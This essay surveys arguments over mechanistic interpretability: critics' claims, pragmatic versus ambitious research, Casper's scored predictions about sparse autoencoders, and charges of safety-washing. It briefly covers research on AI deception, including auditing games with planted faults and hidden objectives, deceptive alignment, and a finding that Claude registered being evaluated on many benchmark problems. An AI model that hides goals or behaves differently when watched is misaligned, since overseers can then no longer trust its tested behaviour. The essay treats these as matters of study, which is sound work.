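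Nanda gave the best reply to the analogy with other sciences when Wiblin asked whether the field was working at the wrong level. He said that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly. He also said that models differ from systems like the weather or wartime Britain. No atom corresponds to Britain's economic forces, but a model sometimes has a direction in its activations that represents something equally abstract. Researchers who study the internals can therefore sometimes find a high-level concept directly, without adding up millions of small effects. Nanda agreed that the field had fixated on one level of description and should try several.

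Hendrycks and Hiscott also say it is only an assumption that a model reasons in ways people could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Even if they are right, an explanation may be too long to use. The practical limits of current methods also support the sceptics. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to explain.

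### The critics' record and their alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from history as well as theory, and in the historical argument they understate what interpretability has achieved. They write in their subtitle that mechanistic interpretability "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", which denies that it has produced even a scientific finding, the lowest level of claim. But researchers had already edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked for directions, it described the train journey to Rome. Nanda, who described this work to Wiblin, thinks the edit probably drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. Even so, researchers learned something from the experiment about how models store and use facts.

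The article's list of failures is also selective. It includes saliency maps, from which Olah had deliberately distanced mechanistic work. The newsletter edition states that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability", but the team had deprioritised only its research on SAEs. AI Frontiers, which published the article, has the correct wording on its website. Newsletter readers would have wrongly concluded that a leading team had abandoned the field.

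As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering (RepE), which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks has a stake in this method, which the article discloses only through the word "we" when it says "we have used RepE" to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous concepts.

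He and Hiscott criticize SAEs for doing worse than a simple baseline, but give no baseline for the successes of their own method, representation engineering. In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting had already steered models far better than difference in means, a very simple way of finding the patterns that representation engineering uses. The claim about unlearning needs checking too. Nanda told Wiblin that the whole subfield of unlearning should rename itself "knowledge suppression", because its methods tend to hide a fact that somebody with full control of the model can recover quite easily. He was speaking generally, so his remark doesn't show that representation engineering has this problem.

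Sceptics can fairly claim the Google DeepMind result in which a linear probe beat SAEs, because the probe looks for a single pattern across many neurons, much as representation engineering does. But if any study of a model's internals counts as mechanistic, much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is already mechanistic interpretability. One reader of the newsletter described an experiment on a small language model in which removing SAE features individually had almost no effect for 13 of 15 features. Removing some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of removing the best single one. Nobody seems to have checked this result independently, but it suggests that a researcher can start from small parts and arrive at the larger patterns that Hendrycks favours.

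### Tests that can miss the value of understanding

A test can also lower estimates of what interpretability can do even when researchers report its result accurately. Richard Ngo made this point in response to the December announcement. He warned that researchers who concentrate on theories of impact and on work that will be useful within ten years will miss important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world before working them out. Ngo also complained that large parts of AI safety no longer try to solve the central problem and settle for small reductions in risk. After objections, he explained that he mostly meant other parts of the field and found pragmatic interpretability considerably more principled.

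Rohin Shah, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's March update, replied that some people simply believe modest approaches can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens that way. Each man was defending his own kind of work. Ngo is developing a general theory of agency, the sort of open-ended research he wants others to value. His examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Newton and forget those whose curiosity led nowhere.

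Part of their disagreement turns on a number that nobody knows. The team aims to see promising signs within two weeks of exploring a new direction, and advises extending the time at most once if no useful task has emerged. Compare a team that gives each direction four weeks with one that gives each direction six months. In a year the quick team can try 13 directions and the patient team 2. Suppose that the patient team recognises every valuable direction it tries, and the quick team recognises only a share $s$ of them. If follow-up work takes no time, the quick team finds more valuable directions when

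$$13s > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \tfrac{2}{13} \approx 15\%$$

So the quick team can discard most of its good ideas and still do better. It does worse if the ideas that take longest to show promise are also worth far more than the rest, which is roughly what Ngo believes. The team accepts that he might be right, and that some of the field should follow its curiosity. It also allows more time in areas where results come slowly, such as designing new kinds of model.

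In 2026, a critic of the December announcement described pragmatic interpretability as a trap. Interpretability research can succeed by teaching people something about a model or by improving a measured result, and the critic expects the second kind of success to crowd out the first. Working with internals takes effort that competing methods don't require, so the research that survives would be whatever beat a low-effort baseline, even if other projects had taught people more. The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations may be made up. This is a poor example, because a well-chosen task would help expose made-up explanations.

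The team partly answers the critic by asking for baseline comparisons mainly when researchers offer a new method. Researchers who offer an explanation can instead test it with a prediction that could fail, such as how the model will behave after a particular intervention. Their work can therefore succeed without outperforming a baseline. But the team also thinks that most contributions relevant to safety are new methods, because findings about today's models may not apply to later ones. In practice, most projects would still need a baseline comparison.

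Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that the more people understand why a safety method works, the better they can tell when it is about to stop working. He also thinks that researchers can measure progress in ambitious interpretability without practical tasks, for example by switching off everything outside a proposed circuit and seeing whether the model still performs. A well-known circuit from 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as he partly acknowledges, because his team trained models to be easy to interpret.

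Gao describes an incentive against strict tests. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker measures. A researcher who adopts a slightly stricter measure may do better science but get a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Scores of zero also make the field look worthless, even if some methods are much closer to success than others. One commenter objected that full understanding is probably impossible, since no person can keep all of a model's detail in mind, and that anyone who settles for a good approximation is already doing pragmatic interpretability.

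Google DeepMind's team replies to defenders of basic science that curiosity-driven work is probably over-represented already, because many researchers enjoy it most. The team concludes that the next researcher should move towards pragmatism. This could be correct even if ambitious research is valuable, since it concerns how to divide researchers between the two approaches. But the team's evidence is mainly its own impression, and it admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its favourite example, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, doesn't clearly support the advice either. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the audit, and by Google DeepMind's account that team follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour and uses measurable tasks mostly as a final check. Google DeepMind considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this and doubts that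 many others could succeed by working the same way.

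## The accusation of safety-washing and the replies to it

Some critics not only consider interpretability overrated but also suspect that AI companies fund it largely to look responsible while they build more powerful models. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed its title as a name for such behaviour, modelled on greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself as kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's main example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, but warned that his source was a book hostile to the company and could be misleading. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word "safetywashing" in 2018, so Scholl probably did more to spread it than to invent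 it.

Scholl's *Safetywashing* allows for cases without deceit, and gives the example of hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guesses that the signs do a little good and that some of the people behind them earnestly care, but he suspects that hotels would care less about waste if water and power were cheaper. His example from AI was a company that wanted to train models to operate all the world's software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He knew only what was on the company's website.

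The word therefore covers accusations that differ a good deal in seriousness and in what a critic must prove:

| Version | What the accuser claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | People present work as useful for safety while believing that it isn't | Private statements that contradict the public ones |
| Sincere work used for legitimacy | The researchers mean well, but their company uses the work to win trust it hasn't earned | Cases in which the company cited the work and gained something it would otherwise not have got |
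| Relabelled capability progress | Work that mainly makes models more capable passes as safety work | Measurements showing that safety improved no more than general ability would predict |

People also accuse others of safety-washing when they disagree about what "safety" means. Stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice makes AI safer, but a reader who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction may still feel misled by the label. One suggestion is to call preventing extinction "existential safety", which would settle some of these disputes without anyone having to judge a researcher's motives.

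### Capability progress relabelled as safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post, studied the relabelling version. Their definition doesn't require anyone to intend it. They wanted to know whether tests that claim to measure safety mostly measure how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then found the weighting of those benchmarks along which the models differed most. This gives each model a single capability score:

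$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

Row $i$ of table $B$ holds model $i$'s standardised results, and $\mathrm{PC}_1$ is the weighting. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

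On two benchmarks that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, models' rankings agreed well with their rankings on general capabilities. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The computing power used in training predicted the benchmark results about as well. A company could therefore raise its alignment scores by training a larger model and announce the improvement as progress on safety.

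Ren and colleagues compare these figures with 0.675, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. This comparison makes Chatbot Arena look more like a capability test than it is, because a score built from 12 benchmarks correlates more strongly with each of them than they do with one another. If the score accounts for 70.8% of the variation, its typical correlation with a capability benchmark is about $\sqrt{0.708} \approx 0.84$. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

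The study shows that relabelling would be easy, but it doesn't show that any particular company has done it. The correlation could also arise because the companies with the most computing power put the most work into making their models behave well. Dan Hendrycks, the study's last-named author and a critic of interpretability, had suggested a different safeguard in a comment on Scholl's post. He wanted any paper that claims to reduce extinction risk from AI to include a questionnaire explaining how. This would make vague claims easier to notice, but a sincere researcher with a bad theory could still fill it in easily.

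This version of the charge applies poorly to interpretability, because making a model larger doesn't automatically produce better explanations of its internals. It could apply better as AI agents take over auditing. Suppose an agent with an interpretability tool finds 60% of planted faults one year and 75% the next, and the company announces that its interpretability has improved. Running the same agents without the tool would be enough to test that claim. If they also went from 60% to 75%, the whole gain came from a more capable agent, and the tool contributed nothing in either year.

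### Research that makes a company look responsible

In his 2023 critique of nearly every theory of impact for interpretability, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote that he felt part of safety research exists to legitimise capability work at the big companies. He added that this was not specific to interpretability. If he is right, moving the same people to another safety team at the same company would not help. The charge is then an argument against doing safety research for these employers, and only incidentally against studying a model's internals.

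He later graded the claims in his post. He thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability would do harm by making models more capable. But he still held, with 70–90% confidence, that the field is overhyped and that companies use it for safety-washing, and he wrote that the situation had not changed much. His general view of the field had improved by then, which makes it more notable that he kept this complaint. However, he gave no examples, so the grade is only his opinion, and he still needed a case in which a company gained something by pointing to its research.

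Charbel-Raphaël had been most critical of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and asked for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied in a personal capacity that he saw the work mainly as a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning new things people can do to a model, which researchers could then use to build alignment techniques. This is a sensible reason to do the research, and it addresses the suspicion that the company's researchers had none. It does not address the charge that companies use interpretability to gain legitimacy, because well-motivated research can make a company look responsible just as easily as pointless research can.

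Campaigners who want to slow or stop AI development make the charge more broadly. Charbel-Raphaël would like the world to wait a couple of decades before trying to align very powerful systems. Another opponent of the race to build such systems argues that technical safety research at the leading companies does net harm. This writer complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' risky past behaviour. The writer also said that some of the jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support.

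The complaint about job titles is easy to check, and if it is accurate, the label was wrong whatever one thinks of the employer. The claim of net harm depends on what a company would do without its safety staff. If it would build the same models at the same speed, their work is a gain, however small. If it would have to slow down because it lost recruits, customers or the goodwill of legislators, their work might do harm even if every result they publish is correct. Useful evidence would show that engineers joined a company only because of its safety team, or that officials dropped a rule after hearing about its research. Andreessen Horowitz's black-box claim isn't such evidence, because the firm didn't employ the researchers.

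### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper's charge against Anthropic in May 2024 was narrower, and it came with numbers. On 5 May he published ten predictions about the company's next paper on sparse autoencoders. It appeared on 21 May as "Scaling Monosemanticity", and Casper judged that it had fulfilled three of them. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a prediction market, reproduces the full list:

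| Prediction, in brief | Probability | Fulfilled? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates a feature and find it coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Steering with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Using an SAE to strip a model of abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No | −0.20 |
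| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting unusual inputs with an SAE | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |

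Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for doing something to which he had assigned probability $p$, and took away $p$ points if the paper did not do it. Let $x_i$ be 1 for a fulfilled prediction and 0 for an unfulfilled one. A fulfilled prediction then earns $1-p_i$ and an unfulfilled one earns $0-p_i$, so the total is the number of successes minus the number he expected:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(x_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

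He expected about 3.7 of the ten experiments to succeed, and three did. Those were the three easy ones, of which he had expected 2.74 to succeed. He had expected one success among the seven harder experiments, and there were none.

The shortfall is small. If his probabilities were right and the ten outcomes were independent, a paper had about a 43% chance of scoring below zero. The outcomes were probably not independent, since a team that tries to beat baselines on one task is likely to try on others, and this makes seven failures together more likely. Casper had also said in advance that two of the experiments, the fine-tuning and the removal of unseen abilities, would not really be interpretability. Without them the score rises to −0.34.

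Rohin Shah later objected to a similar list by Casper, arguing that "the next paper" is a fragile test because the result depends on what a team decides to put into one publication. The same objection applies here, since Anthropic could have completed one of these experiments and saved it for another paper.

Casper concluded that the paper "underperformed" his expectations and that he was starting to wonder how far the team's agenda was better explained by safety-washing, aimed at "social media, news, and government", than by practical safety work. He presented this as a suspicion and called the experiments brilliant in the same post. But the score hardly supports a claim about motive. The missing experiments would be evidence of safety-washing only if a team seeking publicity were more likely to omit them than a team doing basic science for the sake of safety. A team doing basic science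 would often leave comparisons with baselines for later, and one seeking publicity would have been eager to announce that SAEs beat every other method, if it had such a result.

Anthropic's team had also declared a long-term plan that required scaling. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a reply that team members often talked about enumerating a model's features to check for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing another goal. Greenblatt doubted that the technology was nearly precise enough to yield more than "a bit or two of evidence". Two bits would change the odds by a factor of four, so a clean result would lower a 10% estimated probability of deception to about 2.7%. That would be useful but far short of assurance. Someone who thinks the plan is poor, as Greenblatt partly did, could still find that it explains the paper better than a desire for publicity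 does.

The question on Manifold was whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that nobody had and invited objections. Eight is a high bar, so the field may still have made a good deal of progress. The result slightly favours Anthropic on the question of motive, because if the whole field could not do these things in a year, Anthropic's failure to do them in one paper needs no special explanation.

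Casper had better grounds for suspicion than the score. He complained that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron seems to have a clear meaning that disappears when researchers look at different data. He called several of its headline sentences motte-and-bailey claims, which sound sweeping but let the writer retreat to something modest when challenged. He also knew that members of the team were aware of the demand for practical comparisons, which critics of interpretability had been making since at least 2016, though the team did not necessarily accept the criticism.

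### Scale, excitement and missing baselines

Chris Leong, a commenter on Casper's post, defended the paper by arguing that people needed to know whether the method scales. He pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not this one. He was right about that, so it made sense for the company to run this one first.

However, the argument doesn't justify leaving out the comparisons, because some would have taken very little work. Another commenter asked Casper why the steering examples in the paper did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had chosen edits that suited their features. He would have preferred them to attempt a list of edits from someone else's work and compare the results with those of ordinary methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, since an SAE needs a lot of computation before it can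 be used for any edits. But the researchers could have compared their edits with prompting just by writing some prompts.

In a small check of the examples Anthropic had published with the paper, Aaron Scher found passages that were plainly about AI as an existential threat but barely activated the feature for it, including one about destroying all rival technology. A developer who used such a feature as an alarm would have to set the threshold close to zero or miss cases like these. Scher said he had picked the example by hand and had not read the paper closely, so his check shows only that the feature's sensitivity is worth measuring. He also suggested a simple benchmark that only Anthropic could have run on Claude, which was to turn down the features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and see whether the model does better on existing sycophancy tests.

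Leong's other defence was that eye-catching results build excitement for interpretability research. Charbel-Raphaël's experience as a teacher supports this. Even his less polished introductions to interpretability engaged students more than his carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions, and he admits to scheduling interpretability early in his course for this reason. But an eye-catching result can attract people even when its limitations are stated beside it, so the need for recruits doesn't justify omitting those limitations. Greenblatt thought he might even prefer less excitement about this style of research. It seemed bad to him for people to overrate a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

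Another commenter claimed that hype is useful because it attracts criticism. The hype did attract Casper's criticism, but that appeared on a forum for people interested in AI safety, while the hype reached newspaper readers and officials.

Leong softened his objection after he noticed the summary at the top of Casper's post. He said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was. Ten months later the company and its collaborators published the hidden-objective game. By Leong's standard, this counts against the accusation, although it is unclear how much the SAEs contributed.

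### How Casper's view changed

In October 2024 Casper asked in the title of a post whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become practically useful. He was fairly hopeful. He listed eight practical results that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI might achieve in fair competition with simpler methods. His probabilities added up to 165%, meaning that he expected about 1.65 of the eight. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour as well as other techniques could.

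He repeated his suspicion of safety-washing but wondered whether he should have spent less time on the field's failures and more on what would happen if it succeeded. Companies might use the tools to make models more capable, and he thought outsiders would find it hard to see how companies used them.

In March 2025 he titled another post "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". In a comment there, he assumed that identifying a problem is 80% of the challenge and that developers would in practice repair it with further training. Less than a week later he published a different objection, arguing that the leading companies give technical alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves. He included most people working on interpretability among those who act as if solving the technical problem were enough. He thinks developers are, more likely than not, already good enough at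 alignment, and that further progress on it speeds up AI development.

Casper therefore came to think better of the tools but not of the companies' priorities. His later argument would apply even to an honest team with excellent tools, so supporters of interpretability can't answer it by pointing to better results.

### The reply that researchers publish their limitations

Anthropic's defenders pointed out in 2024 that its researchers had never claimed to have solved interpretability. Further evidence for this came two months after the SAE paper, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included an essay by Chris Olah, "The Next Five Hurdles", on the problems the field still faced. In an introduction, Anthropic asked readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

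In 2026 Anthropic published a more awkward result, in which three interpretability tools did not help an AI agent predict what would change a model's behaviour, although the researchers had picked all three because they had helped in earlier auditing games. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, received a transcript, a behaviour that occurred in it, and one proposed change to the circumstances, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents worked from the transcript alone, while others could also examine the target model's activations up to five times with one of the tools.

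Those games used models that researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose, so the result is direct evidence that success on planted faults may not carry over to other questions. It does not show that the tools are useless, because a transcript may already contain most of the clues for this task, and five looks at the activations are not many. Still, a company that cared only about making interpretability look good would have had little reason to publish this result.

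The researchers keep publishing the information needed to correct false impressions of their tools, which is strong evidence that they are not deliberately misleading the public. It is much weaker evidence about how the company uses the research, because the limitations and the positive findings often appear in different places. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a post on a personal blog, makes this complaint about natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method for turning activations into readable English. According to the post, the company's announcement left out three structural problems that the paper acknowledges.

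The same post repeats the method's most quotable finding. For 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, the explanations indicated that Claude registered it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who allowed Anthropic to train on their data. Such a large gap suggests that the explanations reflect something in the conversations, but a reader who sees the percentages without the limitations described in the paper can't tell how much to trust them. One blogger's reading of an announcement is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with the May 2024 paper, which left its main caveat out of the list of key results.

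### Honest error and silent insiders

The most thorough argument about motive took place in a LessWrong thread about papers from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers. A critic had objected to two of the papers, and the word "safetywashing" came up. Both sides used reasoning that applies to interpretability, though the argument was not specifically about it.

A defender who knew several of the researchers was confident that they cared about safety but thought they might be wrong. On this view, "bad safety research" is an adequate description of the problem, and adding warped motives makes the explanation more complicated, so it needs extra evidence. The defender could have accepted that the researchers were biased, and would have objected much less to a 10% estimate of the chance of intentional safety-washing.

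The opponent replied that nobody had alleged a conscious plot, and described safety-washing as researchers making mistakes, usually without noticing, that tend to favour their employer's finances or reputation. The opponent compared them to a scientist who studies cigarette safety for a tobacco company. He may have trained under honest professors and may sincerely believe his results, but people would still be right to be suspicious of those results. The defender thought the comparison unfair because many safety researchers had worried about AI for years before they joined a company. The opponent doubted that this was true of most of the fellows.

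So the two were partly answering different questions. Honest error is the simpler explanation for any single overstatement, but it predicts that other errors will make the research look worse than it is. An outsider might, for example, check a company's announcements and find 20 errors about interpretability, 15 of which make the research look better than it is. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 15 or more flattering ones would be only about 2%.

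Even this would not show that the company's interests caused the skew. People who are optimistic about interpretability are more likely to work on it, and they will make optimistic mistakes wherever they are employed. A fair test would compare company researchers with equally enthusiastic academics. Joshi and colleagues surveyed the field's papers and found overly strong wording throughout, which suggests that much of the skew would remain if no company were involved.

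The defender also argued that if Anthropic's researchers were knowingly misleading people, some true believers would have quit and spoken out. As far as the defender knew, none had, even in private. The opponent claimed to have talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe the situation in just those terms. The opponent said they kept quiet partly because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, which Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to enforce. The opponent didn't name these people, so outsiders can't check what they would say. The opponent also recalled that few people had publicly criticised the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed, although many former employees knew it was reckless.

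How much the silence proves depends on how likely somebody was to break it. Start with the 10% chance of intentional safety-washing, and let $q$ be the probability that an insider would have spoken out if it were happening. If nobody would make such an accusation falsely, then after hearing nothing the chance is

$$\frac{0.10\,(1-q)}{0.10\,(1-q) + 0.90}$$

The chance falls to about 1% if $q$ is 90%, but only to 9% if $q$ is 10%. Non-disclosure agreements and valuable shares in the company both lower $q$. And if the skew is unconscious, as the opponent believes, insiders would not know they had anything to report, so their silence is not evidence about whether the skew exists.

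A third participant in the thread suggested another reason for the silence. This person had considered applying to the programme but was leaning towards thinking that all of their own short-term ideas would do more harm than good. They had also noticed in themselves a strong urge to do work that others would respect. If people with such doubts tend to stay away, a company can end up with a team made up entirely of researchers who sincerely believe in their work, without having misled any of them.

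### What employers do with sincere work

In another discussion, a critic of AI companies argued that an organisation's overall incentives usually predict its behaviour better than one team's intentions do. The critic guessed that interpretability teams at these companies are under a lot of pressure to help with capabilities. Someone else found this surprising and expected such teams to have almost complete freedom to choose their research, apart from the influence of hiring and office culture. The critic then described a milder pressure, in which researchers want to impress their colleagues, who are most excited by work that improves the product. Both were guessing, and researchers could feel this milder pressure while still having almost complete freedom to choose their work.

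The researchers' sincerity also doesn't determine how other departments use their results. Anthropic's announcement of the May 2024 paper praised Claude's safety record, which the experiments had not tested. That praise could have been added even if the researchers were sincere, and their candour elsewhere did not prevent it. Defenders who vouch for the team are answering the charge of deception, while critics who point to the announcement are making the charge about legitimacy, so they can both be right.

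Still, not every mention of research in an announcement should be treated as safety-washing. A company that does useful safety work is entitled to say so, and it would have less reason to pay for the work if it got no credit. Scholl's hotel signs save some water even if the manager cares mainly about the bill. The credit becomes a problem when it exceeds what the work has done for safety, and judging that requires comparing the wording with the evidence, as with any other inflated claim.

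OpenAI's agreement to let Goodfire assess its models could test the safety-washing accusation more clearly than anything from 2024, because OpenAI made it after its security breaches, when it badly needed to look more careful. If the findings delay a release or lead OpenAI to retrain a model, the agreement will have contributed to safety, regardless of its effect on the company's reputation. If OpenAI mentions its assessors whenever it talks to legislators but can't name a decision they changed, critics will have much of the evidence that Charbel-Raphaël's charge has lacked.
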